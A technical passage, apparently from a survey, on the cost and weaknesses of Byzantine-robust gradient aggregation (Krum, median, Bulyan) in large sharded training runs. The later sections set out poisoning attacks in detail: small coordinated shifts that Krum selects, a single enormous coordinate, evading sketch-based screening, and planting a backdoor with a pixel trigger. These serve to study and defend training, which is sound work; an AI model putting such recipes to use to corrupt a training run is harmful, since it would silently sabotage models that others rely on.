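The traffic also grows with the full parameter count. For 16 replicas of DeepSeek-V3 with 16-bit gradients and one 400 Gb/s link each, the ring would take 51 seconds and the all-gather almost seven minutes. A batch of 4 million tokens needs only about half the computation of the 70-billion-parameter dense model, so there is less time to overlap the exchange with computation.

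### Where the time goes

Counting operations leaves out the time a GPU spends fetching numbers from its own memory. Take a GPU that reads 3 TB per second and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that it handles the whole 70-billion-parameter aggregation alone. (One GPU could not hold all the updates, so this is only a way of comparing the three costs. Dividing the work over eight GPUs would divide the last two rows by eight.)

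| Task | 16 workers | 1,024 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the other updates over one 400 Gb/s link | 42 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Read every update once from memory | 0.75 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Compute Krum's distances | 0.03 seconds | 110 seconds |

With 16 workers, the GPU spends far more time reading the updates than computing distances, and the reading time depends on the order in which the program reads them. A program that handles one pair of workers at a time reads two full updates for each of the 120 pairs, 33.6 TB in all, and takes 11 seconds. A program runs much faster if it loads a small block of parameters from all 16 updates, adds that block's contribution to all 120 distances and then moves on to the next block.

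Arithmetic takes longer than reading memory above about 450 workers, assuming the GPU runs at its top speed, which applies to matrix multiplication. A program can compute the distances between updates this way, using their dot products, but it loses some precision when two updates are nearly equal. With ordinary GPU instructions, which run at perhaps a fifteenth of that speed, the crossover comes at about 30 workers.

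In either case, moving the updates takes longer than the arithmetic. A GPU with its own 400 Gb/s link can perform 20,000 operations in the time it takes to receive one byte, and Krum needs only about 0.75n operations per byte. The arithmetic would take as long as the transfer only at about 27,000 workers, or 1,800 with ordinary instructions. For a large model on fast GPUs, Krum's quadratic arithmetic therefore matters much less than delivering the updates. The arithmetic matters when the processor is slow relative to the network, or when a cluster has many hundreds of workers and each of them repeats the whole calculation.

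### Updates that the rules discard

Robust rules also waste computation by discarding honest updates. Averaging reduces noise by using all n updates, whereas Multi-Krum, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues define it, averages only n − f − 2 of them. With 16 workers and f = 3, it keeps 11 updates and discards five, even when no worker is corrupted. The discarded updates account for 31% of the cluster's computation, compared with 0.0015% for calculating the distances.

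How much this slows training is less clear. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the slowdown as the ratio of the steps averaging needs to the steps the robust rule needs. They derive a ratio of (n − f − 2)/n for Multi-Krum, which is 0.69 here, and (n − 2f − 2)/n for multi-Bulyan, their combination of Multi-Krum and Bulyan. The latter is 0.5 here, so multi-Bulyan needs twice as many steps as averaging. Damaskinos and colleagues use the square root of such ratios, which would make the slowdown milder. Both analyses concern training in which noise limits progress. A run whose batches are already so large that more data per step barely helps would slow down less.

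El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat the coordinate-wise median as if it kept only a single update. This is too pessimistic when the noise is normally distributed, because the variance of the median of many values is then only about 57% higher than that of their mean. Real gradients can be skewed, though, and the median of skewed values is a biased estimate of the true mean as well as a noisy one.

Experimental results are consistent with this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained a small image classifier with 11 workers, no attack and 5 to 50 examples per worker. The median was noticeably less accurate than plain averaging, while Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan came close to it. Damaskinos and colleagues found that the median never reached the accuracy of ordinary training with 20 examples per worker, but needed no more steps than averaging with 250. Each replica in the 70-billion-parameter example processes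 250,000 tokens per step, so the median may lose little accuracy there, but neither experiment tested language models.

### Measured overheads

The best-known timings of robust rules come from 2019 and 2020. Damaskinos and colleagues built AggregaThor, which adds Multi-Krum and Bulyan to TensorFlow and runs them on a central server. They trained a 1.75-million-parameter network to classify small images, using 19 workers and one server. Each machine had two eight-core CPUs and a 10 Gb/s connection, and no worker was corrupted.

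Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. Part of the slowdown comes from the AggregaThor software itself, which was 7% slower than TensorFlow even when it only averaged. Compared with averaging in AggregaThor, Multi-Krum took about 11% longer and Bulyan about 34% longer.

Aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum, 35% with the median and 52% with Bulyan. Damaskinos and colleagues expected these shares to fall for larger models, where computing the gradients takes longer. Their ResNet-50 test supports this, since Multi-Krum and Bulyan scaled better with added workers than they did on the small network. The shares also depend on the number of tokens or images per step. In a language model, Krum's share of the arithmetic depends on n and T, so adding parameters alone would not reduce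 it.

The median took a larger share than Multi-Krum, even though Multi-Krum has the higher computational complexity. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found the same on a GPU. They filled the memory of a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, with 7 to 39 random vectors and timed only the aggregation. The table gives the largest number of workers for which each rule was faster than PyTorch's median.

| Parameters | Multi-Krum | multi-Bulyan |
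|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 million | 15 | 13 |
| 10 million | 17 | 15 |

A GPU computes distances efficiently because the calculation is a long run of identical additions and multiplications. Finding a median requires many comparisons, which are harder to run in parallel. The time for both distance-based rules grew with the square of n, so they lost their advantage as the number of workers rose. For 16 workers, the formal costs of nd and n²d are a poor guide to which rule runs faster.

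Other researchers tried to reduce the server's work by having several workers compute the same gradients. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) divided 45 workers into 15 groups of three and gave all three workers in a group the same data. The server takes a majority vote within each group, so the robust rule processes only 15 results. This cuts the number of pairs to compare from 990 to 105. When training the image classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG13 on Amazon cloud machines, DETOX made each step up to three times faster than the same robust rules without it, even though every worker computed three times as many gradients.

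That result shows how large a burden aggregation was for a single server with CPUs. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the same approach would be a poor way to save arithmetic, because tripling the gradient computation adds 200% to the training step to reduce aggregation work that adds only 0.0015%. The vote is still useful for removing many corrupted updates before the robust rule is applied.

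Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's ByzShield uses repetition in a way that increases network traffic. The server splits each batch into portions and gives every portion to several workers, and each worker sends a separate gradient for each of its portions. With 25 workers and five gradients from each, the server receives 125 gradients per step instead of 25. Training ResNet-18 with three corrupted workers took 10.8 hours, compared with 4 hours for a version of DETOX and 3.1 hours for a plain median. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy ran their workers on CPUs and suggest that GPU support would reduce the overhead. GPUs would speed up the computation but would not reduce the fivefold traffic. In the 70-billion-parameter example, five gradients per worker would mean 11.2 TB entering the server at every step.

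| Rule or system | Model | Workers and hardware | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, Damaskinos and colleagues | 1.75 million parameters | 19, CPUs | TensorFlow averaging | 19% slower |
| Bulyan, Damaskinos and colleagues | 1.75 million parameters | 19, CPUs | TensorFlow averaging | 43% slower |
| DETOX, Rajput and colleagues | ResNet-18 and VGG13 | 45, CPUs | the same robust rules alone | up to 3 times faster per step |
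| ByzShield, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy | ResNet-18 | 25, CPUs | coordinate-wise median | 3.4 times as long |

All these models have far fewer than a billion parameters, so memory is barely a problem. Sixteen updates for ResNet-50, at four bytes per parameter, take about 1.5 GB, which fits on one ordinary GPU.

The baseline matters even more than the size. AggregaThor's 19% and 43% compare a robust rule with averaging on a central server, which receives nS bytes either way. DETOX and ByzShield use a robust rule on a server as their baseline, which has the same traffic. A large training run starts from a ring all-reduce or a reduce-scatter, so none of these percentages include its largest overhead, the rise in traffic from 262 GB to 2.1 TB per worker.

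## Splitting a robust rule across parameter shards

The median and Krum need every worker's version of a parameter in one place, but different parameters can go to different places. In the all-to-all scheme, each of the n workers cuts its update into n shards and sends shard j to worker j. Worker j then applies the robust rule to the n versions of shard j and sends the result to all workers in an all-gather.

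For the 70-billion-parameter model with 16 workers, a shard is 8.75 GB. Each worker sends 15 shards in the all-to-all and 15 in the all-gather, for a total of 262 GB. This is the same as in a ring all-reduce and an eighth of the 2.1 TB that each worker receives when every worker gets every update.

*ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same exchange for a different reason. This communication library compresses gradients before sending them, and a ring would have to decompress them at every step to add them. ZipCCL's reduce-scatter instead sends the pieces through an all-to-all and adds them on arrival. Replacing that addition with a median would not change the traffic. The all-to-all could even reduce traffic in the many runs that use 32-bit numbers in the reduce-scatter to limit rounding errors, because it does no arithmetic on the way and can send the original 16-bit gradients.

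### What the all-to-all still costs

A reduce-scatter leaves each worker with one summed shard of 8.75 GB. After an all-to-all, each worker has 16 versions of its shard, totaling 140 GB, which is the size of one whole update regardless of the number of workers.

An all-to-all also uses more connections than a ring. With 16 workers, each one sends to a single neighbour in a ring but to 15 others in an all-to-all, so the network carries 240 streams instead of 16. With 1,024 workers, an all-to-all carries more than a million streams.

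Two methods with equal traffic per worker can also put different loads on the slowest links. Suppose the 16 workers sit in four sites of four. In the reduce-scatter phase of a well-ordered ring, only one worker per site sends data to another site, so 131 GB leaves each site. In an all-to-all, each of the four workers sends 12 of its shards to other sites, so 420 GB leaves each site. The ring sends less because it adds up the site's four updates before they leave, which an all-to-all cannot do.

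Lin and colleagues found that whether an ordinary reduce-scatter or their all-to-all is faster depends on the cluster, and their library chooses between them. On their main 64-GPU cluster, the reduce-scatter was faster, even though the all-to-all sent compressed data.

### Coordinate-wise rules

Splitting the median or the trimmed mean across shards gives exactly the same result as computing it on a central server, because each output coordinate depends only on the n values of that coordinate, and all of them arrive at the same holder. Each holder does one-sixteenth of the work. It can also finish one layer before the next arrives, which cuts its memory from 140 GB to 1.75 GB in a model with 80 equal layers.

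Gradient accumulation removes this saving. Many runs process a batch in several parts, and FSDP exchanges gradients after each part and adds the result to a running total, as *SS-HSDP* describes. This does not work for a median, because the sum of the medians can differ from the median of the workers' totals. If three workers have the values 0, 0 and 9 in the first part and 9, 0 and 0 in the second, both medians are 0, so they sum to 0. The workers' totals are 9, 0 and 9, and their median is 9. Either each worker must finish its own total before the exchange, or each holder must keep n running totals, which again takes 140 GB.

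### Exact Krum from partial distances

Squared distances add up across shards just as they do across layers, so the workers can run Krum in four steps after the all-to-all:

1. Each holder computes the squared distance between every two versions of its shard, which gives n(n − 1)/2 partial distances.
2. An all-reduce adds up the partial distances from all holders.
3. Every holder computes the Krum scores from the same totals and selects the same worker.
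4. Each holder keeps the selected worker's version of its shard, and an all-gather distributes the pieces.

The extra all-reduce carries 120 numbers (480 bytes) with 16 workers and about 2 MB with 1,024 workers. The cluster computes each distance only once, so the arithmetic stays at 0.0015% of a training step for 16 workers.

In a small example, five workers each have an update of two numbers. Worker 1 has (5, 1), worker 2 has (9, 5), worker 3 has (4, 6), worker 4 has (6, 4), and worker 5, which is corrupted, has (−10, −10). One machine holds all the first numbers and another holds all the second numbers.

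| Pair | Shard 1 | Shard 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| 2 and 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 and 5 | 225 | 121 | 346 |
| 2 and 5 | 361 | 225 | 586 |
| 3 and 5 | 196 | 256 | 452 |
| 4 and 5 | 256 | 196 | 452 |

With n = 5 and f = 1, a worker's score is the sum of its two smallest totals. Worker 4 scores 8 + 10 = 18 and the others score 34 or more, so both holders keep worker 4's number. The output is (6, 4), which is what Krum would return on a single server and also happens to be the average of the four honest updates.

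The holders have to add distances rather than scores, because a worker's nearest neighbours can differ between shards. Worker 4's two nearest neighbours are workers 1 and 3 in the first shard but workers 2 and 3 in the second. Its scores of 5 on each shard therefore add up to 10 instead of the correct 18.

Multi-Krum splits in the same way, with each holder averaging the selected workers' versions of its shard. Bulyan selects by distance and then works coordinate by coordinate, so both of its stages split. For the geometric median, every guess v in Weiszfeld's algorithm is a weighted average of the updates, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. If Dⱼₖ is the squared distance between updates j and k, then

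‖v − xᵢ‖² = Σⱼ wⱼDᵢⱼ − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖDⱼₖ

The holders can run every pass of the algorithm using only the 120 distances, then read the updates again just once, to compute the final average.

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) also selects updates without assembling any of them, in this case to protect privacy. Its method splits each number in an update, rather than the list of parameters, into two random-looking parts that add up to the original. Two servers each hold one part. With the help of a third server, they compute the distances for Multi-Krum and then combine the selected updates.

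### Rounding and the wait for the last layer

Adding the distances in pieces changes the rounding, which can change the selection when scores are close, as Gillespie showed for multi-Krum. This does little harm if all holders make the same selection, since the candidates have nearly the same score. But if two holders select different workers, the output joins a piece of one worker's update to a piece of another's. A ring all-reduce prevents this because it finishes each total on one worker and copies it to the rest, so all holders use identical numbers.

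Each holder's own sum, which covers 4.4 billion squares, can also lose accuracy. A 32-bit running total stops growing once it is about 16.8 million times as large as the next term. If all the terms were equal, it would miss more than 99% of the sum. Summing blocks separately and then adding the block totals avoids this problem.

Krum still can't select a worker until the last layer has arrived, so the holders keep all versions of all layers until then. This takes 140 GB of memory per replica, or 17.5 GB per GPU if a replica has eight GPUs. Waiting for the last layer adds little time, because the holders can exchange each layer and compute its partial distances while the backward pass continues. Only the 480-byte all-reduce, the selection and the final all-gather remain at the end. Most large runs already wait at this point for gradient clipping, which shortens gradients that are too long.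 Like Krum's distances, the gradient's length is computed from a sum of squares over all shards, and no GPU can update its parameters until that sum is complete.

### Fitting the scheme to a sharded run

If each GPU counts as a worker, an all-to-all replaces the reduce-scatter that FSDP runs for each layer. FSDP already packs the gradients by destination, as an all-to-all requires, and the later all-gather of parameters happens anyway. A median is feasible even with 1,024 GPUs, because each GPU holds 1,024 versions of its shard of one layer, which total 1.75 GB. Krum needs every layer at once, which takes 140 GB on each GPU, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

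The memory requirement is easier to meet when the robust rule treats each replica as one worker. In hybrid sharding, the GPUs that hold the same shard in different replicas can replace their all-reduce with an all-to-all, a robust rule and an all-gather, with the same traffic. With 16 replicas of eight GPUs, each GPU holds 16 versions of a 1.1 GB piece, and the rule sums partial distances across all 128 GPUs. Mittone and Aldinucci (2026), in *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning*, combine shards only by averaging, but their warning about alignment applies equally to robust rules. If the replicas split the model differently, the software may combine unrelated parameters and silently ruin the model.

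*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes hybrid sharding with replica groups of about 4,000 GPUs. Counting each group as one worker, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 workers, so Krum would need only 300 pairwise distances.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among the GPUs of a replica, and pipeline parallelism gives them different layers. For the robust rule, both are further ways of cutting the update into shards. Tensor parallelism also keeps copies of some small parameters on several GPUs, so the distance calculation must count each of these parameters only once.

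Long's claim that robust methods do not carry over to sharded training is therefore wrong about the calculation itself. Medians and Krum give the same result on shards as on whole updates, with the same traffic as an all-reduce. The claim is more convincing for the setting Long has in mind, where no participant can store the whole model and the parts of one replica may belong to different owners. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that in pipeline parallelism, robust aggregation protects the exchange of gradients between replicas, but not the intermediate results that machines within a replica pass to each other. A corrupted machine can send false results to the next stage, and honest machines will then produce bad gradients even though they calculate correctly.

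Krum can still reject such a replica, but the run then loses the whole replica to one corrupted machine, just as it does to one faulty GPU. The scheme also relies on honest holders, since a corrupted one could report false distances or return a false result.

### A separate choice for each layer or shard

Krum would need less memory if it could select a worker for each layer separately and immediately delete the other workers' versions. Each holder could also run Krum on its own shard without exchanging any distances. In the five-worker example, running Krum on each shard gives a different answer from running it on the full gradient.

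| Worker | Update | Score on shard 1 | Score on shard 2 | Score on whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 2 | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | (9, 5) | 25 | 2 | 36 |
| 3 | (4, 6) | 5 | 5 | 34 |
| 4 | (6, 4) | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 (corrupted) | (−10, −10) | 421 | 317 | 798 |

The first holder selects worker 1 and the second selects worker 2, so the output is (5, 5), an update that nobody sent. It lies 1.4 away from the honest average, while choosing by the whole vector gives no error. Separate choices would do better in other examples, and the median also returns updates that nobody sent. But when Krum is split this way, it no longer outputs one worker's real update, and a corrupted worker gets a separate chance to be selected in every shard.

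García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, proved that a rule with Krum's type of guarantee keeps it when applied layer by layer. They also argue that the guarantee improves, because the bound on the angle between Krum's expected output and the true gradient grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This argument omits the length of the gradient, which is shorter in one layer than in the whole vector. Krum's bound on the squared bias is proportional to the number of parameters, so the bounds for the layers add up to the bound for the whole vector.

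The experiments trained small image classifiers with Krum and no attackers. A second variant used the angle between two updates (cosine distance) instead of the distance between them, and shortened the longest updates. The table gives the average test accuracy over the last ten rounds, in percent.

| Dataset | Krum | Layer-wise | Cosine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
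| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| EMNIST, split by writer | 89.9 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, split by person | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |

The headline gain of 16 percentage points comes from the last row, where choosing by layer alone made Krum slightly worse. In the other rows, choosing by layer added about two points. One likely reason is that it draws on several workers' data, whereas plain Krum uses only one worker's. Consistent with this, choosing by layer barely changed accuracy on most datasets for a rule that averages five updates. García-Márquez and colleagues also report good results under attack, but their attackers trained on random labels and enlarged the resulting updates, which does not exploit the separate choice made for each layer.

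Splitting by layer also keeps large layers from dominating the choice of update for small ones. In one of their networks, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer about 600, so the dense layer almost entirely determines which update a whole-vector rule chooses. Splitting by FSDP shard is harder to justify because the shard boundaries depend on the number of GPUs, so the same updates could give a different result on a larger cluster.

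*FedMLAC* (2025), a method for audio classification, removes outliers in each layer and averages the rest. It measures each worker's distance from the plain average of that layer, which is a weak reference point because one very large update can move it.

To protect privacy, *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) hides who sent each piece of an update, so nobody can add up one worker's partial distances across parameter ranges. Its FragKrum rule must therefore run Krum separately on each range. The guarantee holds for a range only if more than 2f + 2 pieces arrive, where f is the number of corrupted pieces in that range.

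### Distances from sampled coordinates

Another shortcut still selects whole update vectors but estimates the distances between them. The simplest estimate computes the squared distance over k randomly chosen coordinates and multiplies it by d/k. It is right on average, and it is accurate if the differences between updates are spread evenly across coordinates.

Estimating the squared distance between two gradients from a random sample of coordinates fails when the differences sit in a few coordinates. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) gives the extreme case of two vectors that differ in only one coordinate. With a million samples from 70 billion coordinates, the estimate is zero in 69,999 cases out of 70,000 and 70,000 times too large in the remaining case.

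### Random projection

Random projection avoids this weakness by mixing all the coordinates. It multiplies each update by a random matrix P with k rows and d columns, whose entries are +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The result, Px, is a list of only k numbers, called a sketch. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee covers any two vectors u and v chosen independently of P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

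(1 − τ)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Pu − Pv‖² ≤ (1 + τ)‖u − v‖²

provided that k is at least C · log(2/δ)/τ², where C is a constant. The number of parameters does not appear in this condition. To keep all 120 distances between 16 updates within 10%, with a 1% chance of failure, about 4,300 numbers per update are enough according to a standard form of the bound.

Projecting with a full matrix of 4,300 rows takes each worker about 8,600 operations per parameter, compared with about 23 for its share of the exact distances. Count Sketch takes only one addition per parameter, because it assigns each coordinate at random to one of k buckets and adds it there with a random sign. Its guarantee is weaker unless the workers combine several such sketches. Both methods are linear, so each GPU can sketch its own shard and the GPUs of a replica can add up the results.

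*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to speed up a central server that already has all the updates. The server selects or weights workers by their projected updates, or sketches, and then combines the original updates. With 50 workers and 4,096 numbers per sketch, the time for Krum on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.9 to 0.07 seconds. The baseline was probably slow, since a modern GPU should compute the 1,225 exact pairwise distances for a network of 100 million parameters in less than a second.

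Krum's accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Bulyan lost five to seven points of accuracy on TinyImageNet under three of the attacks with 30% of workers corrupted, perhaps because its second stage treats each coordinate separately and projection mixes coordinates together. Zuo and colleagues prove that projection multiplies the error bound by at most (1 + τ)/(1 − τ). With their settings and a 1% chance of failure per step, τ is about 0.52, so the bound could roughly triple.

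In sharded training, exact distances already take little work to compute, so sketches are useful only if they reduce traffic, as they can for Krum. The workers exchange sketches of a few kilobytes each, and only the selected worker sends its full update. Broadcasting that update takes as long as sending the vector once, which is 2.8 seconds instead of 5 by Mittone and Aldinucci's formula.

The sketch cannot replace the update itself. Shestakov and colleagues multiply sketches by the transpose of P to recover full-length updates. The result equals the original update on average, but its mean squared length is about (d + k)/k times as large. That factor is three at the 50% compression they timed, and about 16 million when a sketch of 4,300 numbers represents 70 billion parameters.

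### Drawing the projection after the updates

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee fails if an attacker knows P before choosing an update. Suppose the sketch of (x₁, x₂) is x₁ − x₂. The honest update (6, 4) and the update (106, 104) both have the sketch 2. Any projection from d numbers to k leaves at least d − k independent directions in which an update can change without affecting its sketch. An attacker who knows P can compute these directions and move an update any distance along them.

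*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) tests this attack on SketchGuard, a system in which participants train without a server and screen each other's models by their sketches. In the experiment, 50 participants trained a classifier of 834,000 parameters, using Count Sketches of 400 numbers. When 40% of the participants were corrupted and knew the projection in advance, the test error reached 98%.

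In SketchGuard, each participant therefore publishes a cryptographic hash of its model before a public source of randomness determines the projection. The participants then compute and exchange their sketches. A corrupted participant can still lie about its sketch, for example by copying the sketch of the participant it wants to fool. So the receiver downloads the full model of every neighbour whose sketch passes, checks it against the hash, sketches it again, and measures the exact distance before using it. The receiver bans any sender whose model and sketch do not match.

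With these checks, test error stayed within 0.003 of the uncompressed filter's. Traffic fell by 30% when the filter rejected the 30% of participants that were corrupted, but did not fall when there was no attack. Rangwala and colleagues also repeated the tests with sampled coordinates instead of Count Sketch. Error was 94% when the set of coordinates was known, and returned to the normal 29% when the set was drawn after the hashes. Sampling was still noisier than Count Sketch. A corrupted model placed just outside the allowed distance passed the screen 53% of the time with sampling and 18% with Count Sketch, and only the exact check kept it out.

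SketchGuard accepts every model within a fixed distance, so its guarantees do not cover Krum directly. Its largest trained model had 11 million parameters. The extra work also matters more on fast networks. In timings with up to 60 million parameters, the scheme saved time only on links slower than about 4 to 7 Gb/s, far below the 400 Gb/s of the 70-billion-parameter example. With 70 billion parameters, each worker would have to hash 140 GB per step and keep its whole update until the projection is known.

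Selecting workers by sketch does not make it safe to replace the all-to-all with an ordinary ring all-reduce. The ring could produce Multi-Krum's average from sums alone if the rejected workers contributed zeros, but a selected worker could send the sketch of an honest update and then add a different vector to the ring. The other workers can check whether the sketch of the final sum matches the sum of the selected sketches. However, the attacker already knows the projection when it adds its vector, so it can choose a false vector with the right sketch. The hash would expose the fraud only if another machine received that worker's contribution separately, which does not happen in a ring.

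## How small perturbations pass median and distance rules in high dimensions

The sharded versions of the median and Krum return the same result as a central server, so they have the same weaknesses. The most serious one comes from noise. Honest workers train on different examples, so their updates differ slightly in every parameter, and over billions of parameters these small differences add up to long distances. A corrupted worker can make a harmful change that is shorter than those distances. The best-known attacks of this kind date from 2018 to 2021 and were tested mostly on small image classifiers.

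### Distances between honest updates

Suppose each honest update is the true gradient plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that average σ², so an honest update lies about σ√d from the true gradient. The difference between two honest updates contains the noise of both, so they lie about σ√(2d) apart.

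With 70 billion parameters, an honest update is about √d·σ ≈ 265,000σ from the true gradient, and two honest updates are about √(2d)·σ ≈ 374,000σ apart. These distances hardly vary between workers. The first varies by only about 0.7σ, so no honest update is close to the true gradient.

Suppose a corrupted worker sends the true gradient shifted by zσ in every coordinate. Its update contains no noise, so it lies zσ√d from the true gradient and σ√(d(1 + z²)) from each honest update. The table gives these distances as multiples of σ√d.

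| Update | Distance from the true gradient | Distance from an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.41 |
| Corrupted, z = 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Corrupted, z = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Corrupted, z = 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Corrupted, z = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

If z is below 1, the corrupted update is closer to the honest mean than any honest update is, so Krum selects it. Suppose three of 16 workers send the same corrupted update with z = 0.5. Krum scores each worker's update by summing the squared distances to its 11 nearest neighbours. In units of dσ², a corrupted update has two neighbours at distance 0 and nine at 1.25, for a score of 11.25. An honest update has three neighbours at 1.25 and eight at 2, for a score of 19.75.

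The attackers can even go slightly above z = 1, because their identical copies lower each other's scores. Under this noise model, Krum selects a corrupted update as long as

(n − 2f − 1)(1 + z²) < 2(n − f − 2)

For 16 workers with three corrupted, the limit is z = 1.20. At the smallest n that Krum allows, n = 2f + 3, the limit rises to √f.

Krum's output under this attack can be closer to the true gradient than its output with no attack. The attack still does damage because the attackers can shift their updates in the same direction at every step, whereas honest noise changes direction and largely cancels out. If the gradient stayed fixed for 100 steps, the noise from 100 honest updates would add up to a length of about 10σ√d, while 100 shifts with z = 0.5 would add up to 50σ√d.

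Whether a shift can outweigh the gradient depends on how noisy each worker's update is. Suppose the batch is just large enough that the noise in the average of all 16 updates is as long as the true gradient. Averaging 16 updates divides the noise by four, so each worker's own noise is four times as long as the gradient. A shift with z = 0.5 is half as long as that noise, or twice as long as the gradient. Krum's choice depends only on the shift's length, so the attackers can point the shift directly opposite the gradient, and the output is the gradient with its sign reversed.

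The median does not depend on how large an extreme value is, so corrupted workers gain nothing by keeping their values close to the honest ones and can send any large value on the harmful side. Three corrupted workers out of 16 can move the median by about 0.29σ in each coordinate. This error is small for any single parameter, but across all d parameters its length is 0.29σ√d. In the same example, if the gradient has equal size in every coordinate, the shift is 1.2 times the gradient, which is just enough to reverse it.

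### One very large coordinate

An attacker can also put the entire deviation in a single parameter. Suppose the corrupted update equals the true gradient except in one coordinate, where it is off by Δ. Its squared distance from an honest update is dσ² + Δ², which is less than the 2dσ² between two honest updates as long as Δ is below σ√d. In a model with 70 billion parameters, one entry can therefore be off by about 265,000 standard deviations, and Krum still ranks that update above the honest ones.

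*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced this attack and concluded that a proof of convergence is not enough, because training under Krum may converge as proved but to a useless model. The same paper proposed Bulyan as a remedy. Bulyan averages only values near the median, so it excludes an entry that is off by 265,000σ.

The attack is probably less dangerous for language models than one would expect from the number, because it assumes plain gradient descent. Most large language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each coordinate by a running measure of its recent size. A constant error in one coordinate therefore moves that parameter by only about one learning rate per step, however large the error is. A shift of half a standard deviation in every coordinate keeps much more of its effect under Adam, because it is large relative to the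 usual size of each entry and affects all parameters at once.

### *A Little Is Enough*

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned small shifts into a practical attack that works against several rules at once. The corrupted workers all send

mean + zσ

in each coordinate, with a separate mean and σ for every parameter. They do not need to see the honest updates. They compute ordinary updates on their own data first and estimate both quantities from those.

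The choice of z comes from a count of votes. To control the median, the attackers need a majority on their side of it. With 50 workers, a majority is 26. If 12 are corrupted, another 14 honest workers must happen to lie even further out than the corrupted value. In the paper's first version, from February 2019, the calculation is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

and z is the largest value for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For n = 50 and f = 12, s is 14 and the bound is 36/50 = 0.72, so z is about 0.58. For f = 24, only two honest workers have to lie further out, and z rises to 1.75.

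This formula somewhat overstates the shift available to the attacker. It sets z so that 14 of 50 normally distributed values are expected to lie beyond it, but only the 38 honest workers supply such values. Requiring 14 out of 38 gives z ≈ 0.34 for f = 12. In their experiments, Baruch and colleagues used larger shifts than either calculation allows, with z = 1 or 1.5 for 10 to 12 corrupted workers out of 51.

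The first experiment measured how much damage a shift does when nothing filters it out, by applying it to every worker and averaging the results. The networks had about 80,000 parameters for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a million for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the highest test accuracy in percent.

| Shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| z = 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
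| z = 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| z = 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10, the harder task. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to greater variation among the honest workers' gradients, which makes σ larger relative to the gradient.

They then corrupted 20% of the workers on CIFAR-10, with z = 1. In a separate experiment, 12 of the 51 workers used shifts of at most 0.2σ to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that the finished model follows only when a trigger is present. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image, and the attackers wanted the model to classify every image with the square as class 0. The paper reports the first attack's results as relative losses, from 28% for averaging to 66% for Krum. The table shows these results converted to accuracy.

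| Rule | Accuracy under the disruptive attack | Accuracy on normal images with the backdoor | Trigger images assigned to class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best in both experiments. It includes the corrupted updates but dilutes them, so a shift of 1σ by a fifth of the workers moves the average by only 0.2σ. Krum selected a corrupted update and used it in place of the average, and its accuracy matches the 20.9% that Baruch and colleagues measured when all workers were shifted by 1σ. Even with only 5% of the workers corrupted, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its distance stage discards honest updates. It keeps 27 of the 51 workers' updates, and all 12 corrupted ones can be among them.

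Averaging is still unsafe. One corrupted worker can send an enormous vector in case the server averages, while the others use the hidden attack. Averaging also failed to stop the backdoor in an MNIST run with larger shifts, where the model misclassified every trigger image.

Krum's guarantee requires the noise to be small relative to the gradient, and the attack in *A Little Is Enough* works when it is not. According to the paper's conference abstract, the variance between workers has to be high enough. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the paper's message was a tautology, since it shows that defences fail outside their own assumptions. The objection is right about the theorem, but the attack still matters in practice because gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum while noise remains, so a run that satisfies the assumption at the start may violate it later.

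### Reversed gradients and the largest shift that fits

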